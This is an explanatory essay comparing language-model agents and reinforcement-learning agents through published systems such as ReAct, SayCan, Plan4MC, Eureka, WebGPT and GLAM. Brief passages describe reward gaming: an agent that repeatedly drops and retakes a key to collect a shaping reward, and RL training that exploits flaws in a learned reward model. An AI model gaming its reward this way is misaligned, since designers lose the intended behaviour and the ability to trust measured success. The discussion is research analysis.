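# Are language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents converging?

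## Two kinds of agent and four senses of convergence

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The environment may be a game, a web browser, a code repository or a room. A reinforcement-learning agent (RL agent) learns mainly by trial and error. The environment returns a number, called the reward, and training makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. In the classic case, the agent starts from scratch and learns a single environment, as the programs that mastered backgammon and Atari video games did. A language agent pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model writes. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests are the most familiar language agents.

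Language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents developed separately but have since drawn closer, because developers now train language models with reinforcement learning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), opens with the "rapid convergence" of the two fields. But people who forecast a merger mean several different things by it, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

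### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in some state sₜ, which is a complete description of the situation. The agent takes an action aₜ, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps partly at random, and a reward rₜ₊₁ comes back. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

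The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives seven steps from now is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Many RL agents also learn a value function. The value v(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The agent can therefore use its estimate for the next state to improve its estimate for the current one, without waiting for the game to end. Other methods adjust the policy directly, including policy-gradient training, the usual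 choice for language models.

The agent described so far sees the whole state. In most interesting environments it sees only part of it, which is called partial observability. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) presents a generator of text games, in which the program describes a room in words and the player types commands. In one example, the player stands in front of a locked blue chest, and the right move depends on whether the player passed a blue key some rooms ago. The description of the current room doesn't include that, so two different situations can produce the same text. Such a problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, which has a hidden state and a rule for what the agent observes of it. A good policy then has to depend on the history of observations and actions, because the latest observation may not be enough.

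### How a language agent works

The loop that most language agents run goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* starts from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. It then adds any piece of language, called a thought, to the actions the agent can take, alongside the commands that the environment accepts. A thought doesn't change the environment or produce an observation; it only adds to the context on which the next choice depends. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, was frozen, meaning that its weights stayed fixed, and a few human-written examples in the prompt showed it the format.

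The scaffold (many engineers say "harness") is an ordinary program around the model that supplies tools and memory and runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the requested tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The prompt grows with each pass because it includes the history, but the model can take in only a limited amount at once (its context window). Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the history, which serves as the agent's memory of its task, with a shorter stand-in.

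Yao and colleagues tested their agent on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With only one or two examples in the prompt, it beat agents that had learned from between 1,000 and 100,000 task instances. The margin was 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, against an agent trained to imitate expert play, and 10 on WebShop, against agents trained by imitation with or without reinforcement learning. The written reasoning may have contributed less to these results than Yao and colleagues claimed. A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), attributed performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples and the task, and found that even substituting synonyms in the examples could reduce performance. The result is still notable because it shows that a general model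 with a well-matched example can outperform a specialist trained for the task.

### One locked chest, two agents

In a small invented game, a hall contains a locked blue chest with a coin inside, and a drawer in the kitchen to the east contains a blue key. The game gives a reward of 1 when the player takes the coin and nothing before that. The shortest solution has seven commands: go east, open the drawer, take the key, go west, unlock the chest, open the chest, take the coin.

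A classic RL agent starts with random weights. "Chest" and "key" are input patterns without meaning, and the agent has no information that there is a coin to find. It types commands more or less at random. If twenty commands are available at each step, the chance of hitting the right seven in a row is one in 1.28 billion. Longer attempts improve the odds considerably, but most early attempts still earn no reward. When the agent eventually tries the chest, the game replies that it is locked. The reply brings no reward, so on its own it teaches the agent nothing about keys. As long as every attempt scores zero, training has no basis for favoring one command over another. Côté and colleagues treat such sparse rewards as normal for text games, most of which give a reward only every 10 to 20 steps even under optimal play.

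Then one attempt succeeds by luck. Training raises the probability of every command in that trajectory (the full record of the attempt), including those for three pointless trips to the kitchen. Separating the useful commands from the idle ones, which is called credit assignment, takes many more attempts. If all goes well, the values settle at 1 just before the agent takes the coin, 0.9 before it opens the unlocked chest, and so on back to 0.53 at the start. The weights store all this, so the agent starts the next game by walking straight to the drawer. The goal is defined in the reward rule, which is part of the environment's program. The agent has only the habits and estimates that the rule produced. If the designer starts rewarding it for fetching an apple instead, the agent will go on fetching coins until further training changes its weights.

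The language agent's goal is written in its prompt, so replacing "coin" with "apple" will make it look for an apple. A prompt can also include detailed hints. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) ran a language agent on a treasure hunt in TextWorld, with a prompt that stated the task and explained that the object might be in a locked container, that the adjective on a key shows which lock it fits, and that the key might be in another room. Even without such hints, a model trained on ordinary text has read about many locked chests. When our agent tries the lid, the scaffold appends the game's reply to the context, and the model generates the thought that there must be a blue key somewhere. The agent then goes to search the kitchen. This one failure changed its behavior by changing its context, with no reward or weight update. If the context is wiped and the game restarted, the agent may well try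 the locked lid again, unless the scaffold has saved a note.

This process sometimes fails. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled a sample of their agent's failures on a question-answering test and found that 47% were reasoning errors. In one frequent pattern, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. In the chest game, the agent would keep trying the same lid until it ran out of steps. Because the model's weights are frozen, no penalty builds up against the useless action.

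I have drawn the contrast at its sharpest.

An RL policy with memory can change course within an attempt if training has rewarded it for doing so, and a designer can give an RL agent its goal as part of the input. A language agent's goal comes only partly from the prompt, since training made the model ready to pursue whatever the prompt names.

### Two disputes over words

Both words in the phrase "RL agent" are in dispute. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to "agent". RL researchers call any network they train an agent, a habit older than deep learning, and Turner argues that using the word assumes without evidence that the network plans and pursues goals. He prefers "policy" until there is evidence of how the network works inside. He leans towards the view that reinforcement learning ties a pretrained model's abilities together into the pursuit of goals, but he treats this as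 an empirical guess that can't be settled by the algorithm's name. Others prefer to keep the textbook word and correct the intuitions that come with it.

In a language agent, the candidate for agenthood is the network together with the program that runs it repeatedly and connects it to an environment. The network by itself is only a function from inputs to outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), makes the same division from an engineering perspective, defining an agentic language model as a model plus a harness.

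Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, defines reinforcement learning narrowly. On the broadest reading, the term covers any task that can be stated as maximising a score, which is nearly all of AI. Byrnes keeps it for cases where outputs can be better or worse, but nobody has the right answer for any particular output even afterwards, so the system has to try things and keep what works. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, doesn't count because the text always supplies the correct next word. The chest game does count, because a player who never reached the coin does not find out which command it should have typed. A developer can teach a model to use tools by having it copy recorded human sessions, where every step has a right answer, or by letting it try and scoring the result. Only the second method is reinforcement learning in Byrnes's sense, and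 he expects it to make a system's outputs harder to predict.

### Four things "convergence" can mean

The most modest claim is combination, in which a language model plans and a separate part of the same system, trained by reinforcement learning, carries out the steps. In a physical version of the chest game, the model would write "fetch the blue key" and a learned controller would move the robot's arm. To count, the controller must have learned from reward, and replacing either part with something cruder should lower performance. A language model that calls a hand-written grasping routine does not count, since it is only a language agent with a tool.

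In shared training, the language model itself learns to act by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from the earlier practice of training models on human preferences, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one score, so the decision problem is a single step long. In what they call agentic RL, the model acts over many steps in a partially observable environment, and its outputs include both plain text and actions. Training maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, whether these are given on completion or for progress along the way. This is the classic RL objective, applied to a pretrained model instead of a blank network. Evidence of shared training would be a training record in which rewards from multi-step tasks changed the model's weights, plus a comparison on unseen tasks before and after training, with the scaffold held fixed.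 Describing a language agent in RL notation is not evidence, since Yao and colleagues also wrote their frozen model as a policy.

Learning in use means that the agent keeps improving from the results of its own work after release. Suppose that on Monday it meets a chest that opens only after three knocks. By Friday it should open such chests faster than an identical copy that spent the week idle, and it should not have become worse at anything else, since continual learning requires both. What counts as learning is less clear. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that use feedback from the world to adapt their policy, and they see a growing role for learning at inference time, when the trained model is answering queries. On that reading, an agent that fails to open a lid and then searches for the key might already be learning. Under a stricter test, the gain must outlast the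 context, either in the weights or in a memory that the agent carries from task to task. The stricter test is more useful because almost any working language agent passes the looser one.

Convergence on one design across domains would mean that the same kind of agent performs best in software, games and robotics. Only head-to-head results against specialist agents in each domain can support this claim, and the specialists must have comparable information and training. The claim also needs a specific definition of "the same kind", such as a pretrained model running in a tool loop. Otherwise, any two systems that contain a neural network would count.

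Showing that one of these claims is true settles little about the others. A frozen language model that directs RL-trained robot skills fully combines the two kinds of agent, but they share no training. A coding model trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of repositories is a clear case of shared training, but if its developer fixes the weights at release and the scaffold saves no notes, it learns nothing lasting from its work after that. Classic RL agents often had the same limit, because their policies stopped changing when training ended, so an agent that learned in use would match the ambitions of the RL tradition better than its common practice. A frozen model that keeps good notes might improve in use without any reinforcement learning. In the WebShop result, a frozen language model beat systems that had trained on the task, including ones that used reinforcement learning. Taken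 at face value, this supports the claim of one design across domains, but it involves no merger of the two kinds of agent.

Some of the claims, if true, make others less likely. If reinforcement learning can teach a language model to do the low-level acting itself, engineers have less reason to attach a separate RL-trained part, so combination becomes rarer as shared training succeeds. Shared training could also go well in software, where a test suite can score an attempt in seconds, but stall in robotics, where attempts are slow and break things. The two kinds of agent would then have merged in software but not in robotics.

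## Language planners that call reinforcement-learned skills

In 2022 a language model could describe how to tidy a kitchen but could not move a robot's arm, while a policy trained with reinforcement learning (RL) could make the arm grasp a can but could not act on a request for something to eat after a workout. Joining the two as separate parts was an obvious way to get both abilities, and several research groups tried it within about a year. Some people suggested that capable agents in general might take this form, with a language model controlling the agent and RL-trained modules handling tasks where knowledge from text isn't enough.

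### SayCan: usefulness times feasibility

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a kitchen robot built at Google. The work started from the problem that a language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is a reasonable reply in general but useless to a robot that doesn't have one.

SayCan therefore works from a fixed list of skills. Each skill has a policy that moves the robot, a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and a value function. The program scores each skill's usefulness by computing the probability that the language model assigns to its description as the next step in answering the user's request. The program can only choose skills on the list, because the model scores these descriptions rather than writing a plan freely.

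The value function supplies a second score, for feasibility. In training, a skill earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the expected return from a given state is just the probability that the skill will succeed from there. SayCan multiplies the two scores:

score = p(description | request and steps so far) × p(success | current state, description)

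The product is the probability that the skill will advance the request, if we assume that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model assigned to it. The second assumption is a simplification, because the language model's probability measures how well a phrase continues a text, which is only a proxy for whether the step is the right one.

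Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is on a counter across the room. The language model scores "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "go to the sponge" at 0.3. The value function estimates that, from where the robot stands, the chance of success is 0.1 for the grasp and 0.9 for the drive. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill, getting 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot goes to the sponge first. SayCan then adds that step to the prompt and scores the whole list again. With the sponge in reach, the value of picking it up might rise to 0.8. If the language model's score stays at 0.5, the product is now 0.40 and the robot tries to pick up the sponge. The cycle repeats until "done" scores highest.

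### What the kitchen tests showed

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions, from letting go of a can to errands that take ten or more skills in a row. The language model was again PaLM-540B. Human raters judged separately whether the chosen skills suited the instruction and whether the robot carried it out. In a mock kitchen, where the skills had been trained, the plan was right 84% of the time and the robot completed the job 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so planning success was 3 percentage points lower and completion 14 points lower. The gap was widest for one group of 15 instructions, where the plans were right 93% of the time in both kitchens but completion fell from 87% to 47%.

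SayCan clearly meets one requirement for combining the two approaches, which is that both parts matter. When the researchers removed the language model and gave instructions directly to the skill policy, the robot completed none of them. Matching each instruction to the nearest known command raised completion to 9%. When they kept the language model but removed the value functions, correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, on 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and the room, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. Across all instructions, the value functions cut planning failures by about half, from 33% to 16%, which describes their effect more accurately than the statement by Ahn and colleagues that this grounding nearly doubles performance.

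The team trained skills both by imitating human demonstrations and by reinforcement learning (RL), and the imitation-trained policies succeeded more often at that stage. The value functions, which estimated what the robot could do, came from RL. RL therefore contributed more clearly to these estimates than to the skills themselves. The estimates can also come from another source. In a tabletop version that the team released publicly, an object detector provided them because the policy used there had no value function.

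Keeping the parts separate has a large practical advantage because engineers can upgrade each one on its own. With FLAN, an older and smaller language model, the same robot planned 70% of the instructions correctly and completed 61%. Switching to PaLM raised those rates by 14 and 13 percentage points without any new robot training.

### Plan4MC: a game too long for trial and error

The kitchen errands were short compared with tasks in Minecraft, an open-world game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. A single goal there can take thousands of steps, and RL from scratch performs badly. *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a leading method that needed more than 10 million steps to harvest cobblestones. Part of the difficulty is distance. A policy that acts at random gets about 5 blocks from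 its start in 500 steps, while trees on the plains are usually more than 20 blocks away. This is the locked-chest problem on a much larger map, because an agent learning woodcutting may never reach a tree.

Their system, Plan4MC, cuts each task into skills of three types:

- Finding skills explore until a target comes into view. One network proposes places to go and earns reward for covering new ground, and another earns reward for getting closer to the proposed place.
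- Manipulation skills, such as milking a cow, start with the target nearby. The reward combines success with a score from MineCLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well recent game images match a description of the skill.
- Crafting skills turn materials into tools. In the simulator each is a single built-in action, so there is nothing to learn. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a survey of ways to join the two technologies, counts crafting among the RL-trained skills, which overstates the role of learning a little.

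In Plan4MC, an ordinary search program, not the language model, does the planning while the agent plays, although people often describe the system as a language planner on top of RL skills. Before any task begins, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) fills in a record for each skill. The record for a stone pickaxe, for instance, lists three cobblestones and two sticks as consumed, a crafting table as required nearby, and one pickaxe as the product. Together the records form a graph with hundreds of nodes. The search program starts at the goal and works backwards to whatever the agent still lacks. After every skill it checks the inventory and searches again, so a skill that failed appears again in the next plan.

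Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 40 tasks, which took 25 skill executions on average and 121 at most. They also tested several altered versions. In one, ChatGPT planned during the task, using the same skills and getting feedback after each skill. In another, the plan was fixed at the start and the run stopped at the first failure. A third had no finding skills. They also trained an RL agent called MineAgent on each task without splitting the task into skills. The table gives average success rates.

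| Task group | Plan4MC | ChatGPT plans live | No replanning | No finding skills | RL without skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting trees | 41.7% | 26.0% | 18.3% | 18.7% | 0.3% |
| Mining stone | 29.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| Mining ores | 26.7% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Animals and monsters | 32.0% | 24.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.1% |

MineAgent had 7 million steps of practice, as many as all of Plan4MC's skills together, and the researchers hard-coded its crafting. Plan4MC's better results therefore came from dividing the problem into pieces rather than from more practice. ChatGPT, planning live, came fairly close to Plan4MC on the animal tasks, most of which need fewer than ten planning steps, but did far worse on mining. That result comes from a 2023 model and doesn't establish a limit on today's language planners.

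The result without replanning is the more lasting lesson, because the arithmetic behind it doesn't depend on the model. If each of 20 skills works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 12% of the time. The Plan4MC manipulation skills that Yuan and colleagues measured were much less reliable, succeeding between 16% and 77% of the time in the test runs. Replanning helped many attempts succeed, but the full system still failed more often than it succeeded in every group. The paper's claim that Plan4MC accomplishes all 40 tasks can therefore only mean that the agent sometimes succeeds at each.

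### Eureka: the language model writes the reward

SayCan and Plan4MC both needed people to decide what each skill should be rewarded for, which is slow work. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of RL researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were not as good as they could be. In the chest game, a designer might add a small reward for taking the key, so that the agent has something to learn from before it gets its first coin. If the agent gets that reward every time it takes the key, it may learn to keep dropping the key and taking it again.

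Eureka uses GPT-4 for this job. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulated environment, without any existing reward code, and a short description of the task, then writes 16 candidate reward functions as computer programs. The system trains a policy on each one that runs and scores the policies by a fixed measure of success at the task. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate, with a summary of how each term in the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. A search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidates. The summary helps GPT-4 identify which term was at fault, which it can't do from a success score alone. Without the summary, average performance on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

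Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with rewards written by experts on 29 simulated tasks involving 10 kinds of robot. They report that Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since it corresponds to 24 of the 29 tasks, the number on which Eureka matched or beat the experts. However, the training settings had been tuned to make the human rewards work well, which favored the experts. The most striking result was a simulated hand that spun a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained further on the spinning sequence with the same reward. A policy trained directly on spinning did not complete a single cycle.

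After training, the controller runs without GPT-4. Eureka is therefore a weaker combination than SayCan, closer to an automated engineer than to a planner. It also needs a reliable measure of success, which a person still has to supply, and practice that can be repeated hundreds of times. Both are often missing outside a simulator.

### Planner, reward or actor

*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) sorts such systems by the language model's role. As a planner, the model breaks a task into sub-goals, either all at once or one at a time. As a reward, it writes the reward program or scores the agent's behavior directly. As an agent (called an actor in other versions of the scheme), it picks the actions, with weights that are either frozen or trained for the purpose. In this scheme, SayCan is a step-by-step planner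 and Eureka belongs under reward. Plan4MC partly fits both categories, because GPT-3.5 prepares the facts for its planner and MineCLIP, which Schoepp and colleagues list as a reward model, helps train its skills.

The three jobs in this scheme bear on different claims about convergence. A language model that plans for an RL-trained controller combines the two kinds of agent. One that writes rewards leaves the finished controller as separate from language as before. When a language model acts and its own weights are trained by reward, the two kinds of agent share a training method. Examples of this already existed in 2023. GLAM, which Schoepp and colleagues describe, used a language model as the policy in a text environment and trained it by RL as it played.

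Some systems do not clearly separate the planner from the skills. In LLaRP, a frozen language model sits between a component that processes images and one that produces actions, and RL trains the components around it. The survey by Schoepp and colleagues lists LLaRP among planners, but engineers could hardly remove the planner and test it by itself, as Ahn and colleagues did with SayCan.

*Voyager* (2023) uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft without training any weights, through RL or otherwise. GPT-4 explores the game, writes skills as program code and stores them in a library for reuse, even in a newly generated world. The paper reports that Voyager did better than earlier agents at discovering items, progressing through the game's tools and crossing varied terrain. Because it keeps skills beyond the task that produced them, Voyager arguably learns during use, unlike Plan4MC, whose policies are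 fixed after training.

The two papers still suggest that reinforcement learning is worth the trouble when no one can write the low-level commands by hand. Ma and colleagues, who count Voyager among the systems that act by writing code, observe that most such systems rely on known motion primitives, which are ready-made commands for basic movements. A program can call a command to walk to a tree only if someone has already written it. Plan4MC had to learn its movements from images and a few extra readings such as location. Yuan and colleagues mention Voyager but did not run it on their 40 tasks, so the two papers don't show which approach plays better.

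### A forecast that language agents would lead

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, turned this division of labor into a forecast in 2023. By a language agent they meant something quite specific: a program that keeps an agent's beliefs, desires and plans in text files and repeatedly calls a language model to update them and choose what to do. Their main example was a simulated town whose inhabitants remembered their days in writing and planned the next one. They thought it likely that developers would deploy agents of this kind widely, for four reasons:

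- The files and the loop add long-term planning to a language model, so language agents are more capable than rival designs.
- People can give them instructions in ordinary language, which makes them easier to use.
- Governments, companies and consumers prefer systems whose reasons they can read, and this creates demand even where performance is equal.
- Language agents are safer, in the authors' view, and that will attract investment.

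They also expected language agents to be very good at reasoning in words but thought these agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation. If RL agents did better on such tasks, funding would shift back to reinforcement learning. One response, they wrote, would be a more complex design that keeps the readable beliefs and plans and adds modules that use reinforcement learning for narrow tasks, such as learning to use a particular tool or feature of the environment. SayCan already had roughly this design. They proposed the modules in case language agents fell behind, and did not predict that every successful agent would need them.

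They identified a real weakness, since text contains a lot about what a sponge is for and very little about how much force a particular gripper should apply to one. The four reasons are less useful than they seem for settling which design will win. Plain-language instructions and readable plan files come from the scaffold, and a developer can keep both while training the model inside it by reinforcement learning. So convenience and readability favor language agents over the old kind of RL agent, but they give developers no reason to avoid RL training for the language model.

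A commenter on the essay expected developers to use human feedback to train variants of language models to behave as agents, with one model for short conversations and another for autonomous work, because such systems would be more useful, be more profitable or work better. Kirk-Giannini replied that a model trained to act and left to run on its own was quite different from the architecture the essay discussed, and that the essay's argument required only that some ways of building a language agent are safer. The commenter answered that the forecast required more, because someone would have to persuade a lot of developers to use only the safer kind.

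I think the commenter had the better of this exchange.

Developers may not choose a safe design even if one exists, and they have since put a great deal of effort into training language models to act. But the case for separate modules was always strongest for physical skills, such as gripping objects, which a robot doesn't get better at when a language model is trained to edit code.

### Where the seams give way

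Ahn and colleagues identified the range and ability of the robot's skills as SayCan's main bottleneck. In their example, a user reports a spill, and the robot finds a sponge, picks it up, brings it to the user and stops. The plan doesn't include wiping because wiping isn't on the list of skills, and a better language model couldn't add it. New skills have to be built separately from the planner. When the team added drawer skills, each needed a policy and a value function. SayCan planned all 21 requests involving drawers correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

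An error in one part can also cause errors in the other. If the value function wrongly gives "pick up the sponge" a 0.9 while the robot is still across the room, the product is now 0.45, higher than the 0.27 for going there, so the robot tries to grasp a sponge it can't reach. SayCan then adds "pick up the sponge" to the prompt as a completed step, and the language model proceeds to delivering the sponge, which the robot doesn't have. The value function may detect the problem at the next step, but the language model receives no information that the grasp failed. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't easily respond when a skill fails despite a high value. They traced 65% of the robot's errors to the language model, which often stopped before the job was finished, and 35% to the feasibility scores.

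Later systems addressed many of these problems. According to Schoepp and colleagues, Inner Monologue (2022) feeds the planner reports from a success detector, descriptions of the scene and answers from people. BOSS (2023) lets the agent add new skills to its library as it practices. In Plan-Seq-Learn (2024), which has no preset skill library, the language model names regions for the robot to reach, a conventional motion planner moves the arm there, and RL handles the contact with the object. In SayTap (2023), the language model writes a pattern of when each foot of a four-legged robot should touch the ground, rather than choosing among named skills, and an RL-trained policy follows the pattern.

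These changes let the language model and the skills exchange more information, but the connection between them still limits what they can share. Schoepp and colleagues note that turning sensor readings and movements into text loses detail that precise control needs. The language model also doesn't easily benefit from what the skills learn. A SayCan skill can improve with practice while the language model stays unchanged, and Ahn and colleagues left open how a robot's experience might improve the model. One direct approach is to train the language model itself to act.

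The split remains attractive where several machines have to react quickly and long exchanges between language models would slow them down. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning with LLM-based Planner and Graph-based Policy* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for teams of simulated household robots. GPT-4 breaks an instruction into subtasks, and a second copy checks them. In one example, the plan put a plate into a closed microwave, and the checker sent it back for correction. GPT-4 also maps how the robots' actions depend on one another and writes the reward function, including penalties for collisions. RL-trained policies then control the robots.

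Jia and colleagues compared their design with a single language model that planned for all the robots, and with a setup in which each robot had its own language model and the robots coordinated by dialogue. They report a higher success rate, shorter completion times and lower language-model costs than either alternative. The tests covered only four simulated scenes, with tasks the team designed. The published algorithm calls the language model at every time step to redraw the graph, so it still has some of the delay the design was meant to avoid.

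Developers have less reason to pair a language planner with RL-trained skills in software than in robotics. A coding agent such as Codex calls ordinary commands that already work reliably, so a separate RL-trained controller has no motor skill to learn. Robots still have to acquire motor skills, but planner-and-controller systems now compete with single models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements.

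## The case that the two kinds of agent have merged

Shunyu Yao, who led the work on ReAct, argues that training the language model itself to act has already succeeded. In *The Second Half*, an essay he published in April 2025 while a researcher at OpenAI, he writes that reinforcement learning (RL) "finally generalizes". He claims that one recipe now handles software engineering, olympiad mathematics, creative writing, mouse-and-keyboard control and long-form question answering. Researchers used to spend entire doctorates on a narrow part of one of these.

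### Algorithm, environment and priors

Yao divides RL into three components: the environment, the algorithm by which the agent learns from reward, and the priors, meaning whatever the agent knows before training starts. For a long time researchers worked mainly on algorithms and treated the other two as fixed or minimal. Yao remarks that the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, contains almost nothing about environments or priors. (Sutton, for his part, denies that text gives an agent a useful prior.)

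Deep RL showed that environments mattered more than this division of effort implied, because an algorithm often did well only in the kind of environment where it was developed. OpenAI's first plan was therefore to build the environments that people cared about. Its Gym software gave researchers a standard set of games, and it later tried to turn the web and the whole computer into games through two projects, World of Bits and Universe. Under this plan, a good enough algorithm would then learn to do anything a person can do on a computer. The plan produced agents that mastered the video game Dota and controlled robotic hands, but none that came close to using a computer or navigating the web. Agents trained in one domain also didn't transfer to another.

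Yao argues that the missing piece was priors, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 supplied. Pretraining on text gives a model common sense and a command of language without reinforcement learning, and further training can direct these towards chatting or browsing.

These priors worked well for conversation but much less well for controlling computers or playing games, which look less like ordinary internet text. Yao's remedy, as in ReAct, is to count thoughts as actions. A pretrained model can continue a thought such as "this dungeon is dangerous, and the locked chest may hold a weapon", so thinking lets the agent apply general knowledge to a game it has never played.

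Yao concludes that once the priors and the thoughts are in place, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part", and that the field had its priorities backwards. As evidence he lists OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before they answer; R1, a similar model from the Chinese company DeepSeek; and OpenAI's agents for web research and computer use. The essay reports no experiment of its own, but its account of how the field reached this point can be compared with the papers on the early systems, one of which was Yao's.

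### CALM and WebGPT

Yao calls CALM, introduced in *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020), the first agent built on a pretrained language model. CALM plays text adventures such as Zork, where the vocabulary allows roughly 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them nonsense. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to predict a player's next command, using 426 transcripts of people playing such games. In a new game, GPT-2 proposes 30 commands at each step, and a separate, smaller network picks one. RL trains only the smaller network, on the score of that one game. CALM's design was therefore closer to SayCan's than to that of a language model trained by RL to play games, though it is sometimes remembered as the latter.

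The team tested CALM on 28 games that were not in the transcripts. The table gives the average share of the maximum score for CALM and several variants.

| Source of the proposed commands | How the agent chose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained on general text, then on transcripts | RL | 9.4% |
| The same network, trained on transcripts only | RL | 6.8% |
| Word-pair counts from the transcripts | RL | 5.5% |
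| GPT-2, as in the first row | At random | 1.8% |
| A list of valid commands from the test software | RL | 13.0% |

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both contributed, although the team ran the second and fourth versions only once. Pretraining on general text was not enough by itself, because without the transcripts GPT-2 failed to produce commands that the games could parse.

In his essay, Yao recalls that the agent needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and did not transfer to new ones. The paper gives one million steps per training run, and only one of the system's two parts failed to transfer. The pretrained GPT-2's proposals carried over to games it had never seen, but the RL-trained network that chose among them had to be trained from scratch for each game. This supports Yao's emphasis on priors better than his own summary does. Yao and colleagues had deliberately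 not trained GPT-2 on rewards, because they expected RL to overfit it to one game and damage its general knowledge.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model read a summary of the current page and wrote a command, such as to run a search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation, until it stopped and composed an answer. GPT-3 couldn't produce these commands in the right format without training, so the researchers first trained it to copy about 6,000 recorded sessions of people using the browser. They also asked people to compare pairs of answers, trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and used its score at the end of each session as the reward for reinforcement learning. The rewards from this multi-step task changed the language model's own weights, so WebGPT is a case of a language-model agent trained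 as a reinforcement-learning agent.

The reinforcement learning did not help much, however. People preferred the RL-trained model's answers to the imitation-trained model's 58% of the time. A cruder method was to generate 64 answers with the imitation-trained model and keep the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the imitation-trained model's usual ones 68% of the time. Adding RL to this method brought little further benefit, so the team left it out of the final system. People preferred that system's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

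Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which were useful, and RL is more prone to exploit flaws in the reward model. The RL training also focused more on writing answers than on browsing, because the team followed each full session with 15 extra rounds of answering from the same sources. WebGPT is good evidence that a pretrained model can learn to act, but it learned to do so mostly by copying people.

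### GLAM: the language model as the policy

Two years later, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) ran a clearer test of RL with a method called GLAM, described in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They used Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, while the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion. The model moved through a simulated room described in words, using six commands such as "turn left" and "pick up". Its tasks included walking to a named object, putting one object next to another, and unlocking a door with the key of the matching color, which is close to our chest game. As in SayCan, a program computed the probability that the language model gave to each command. In GLAM, the agent then drew its next command from those probabilities, and PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, updated the model's weights using rewards for finished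 tasks.

GLAM's model reached an average success rate of 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. After 1.5 million steps, a version of the model without pretraining was still below 20%, and so was a small RL agent of the type that chose commands in CALM. A third comparison agent, which received the room as symbols, an easier input than text, reached almost 40%. The comparisons are imperfect because the small RL agent had only about a million parameters, and the version without pretraining needed a different output layer because the scoring method failed without pretraining. But the gap is far too wide for these differences to explain.

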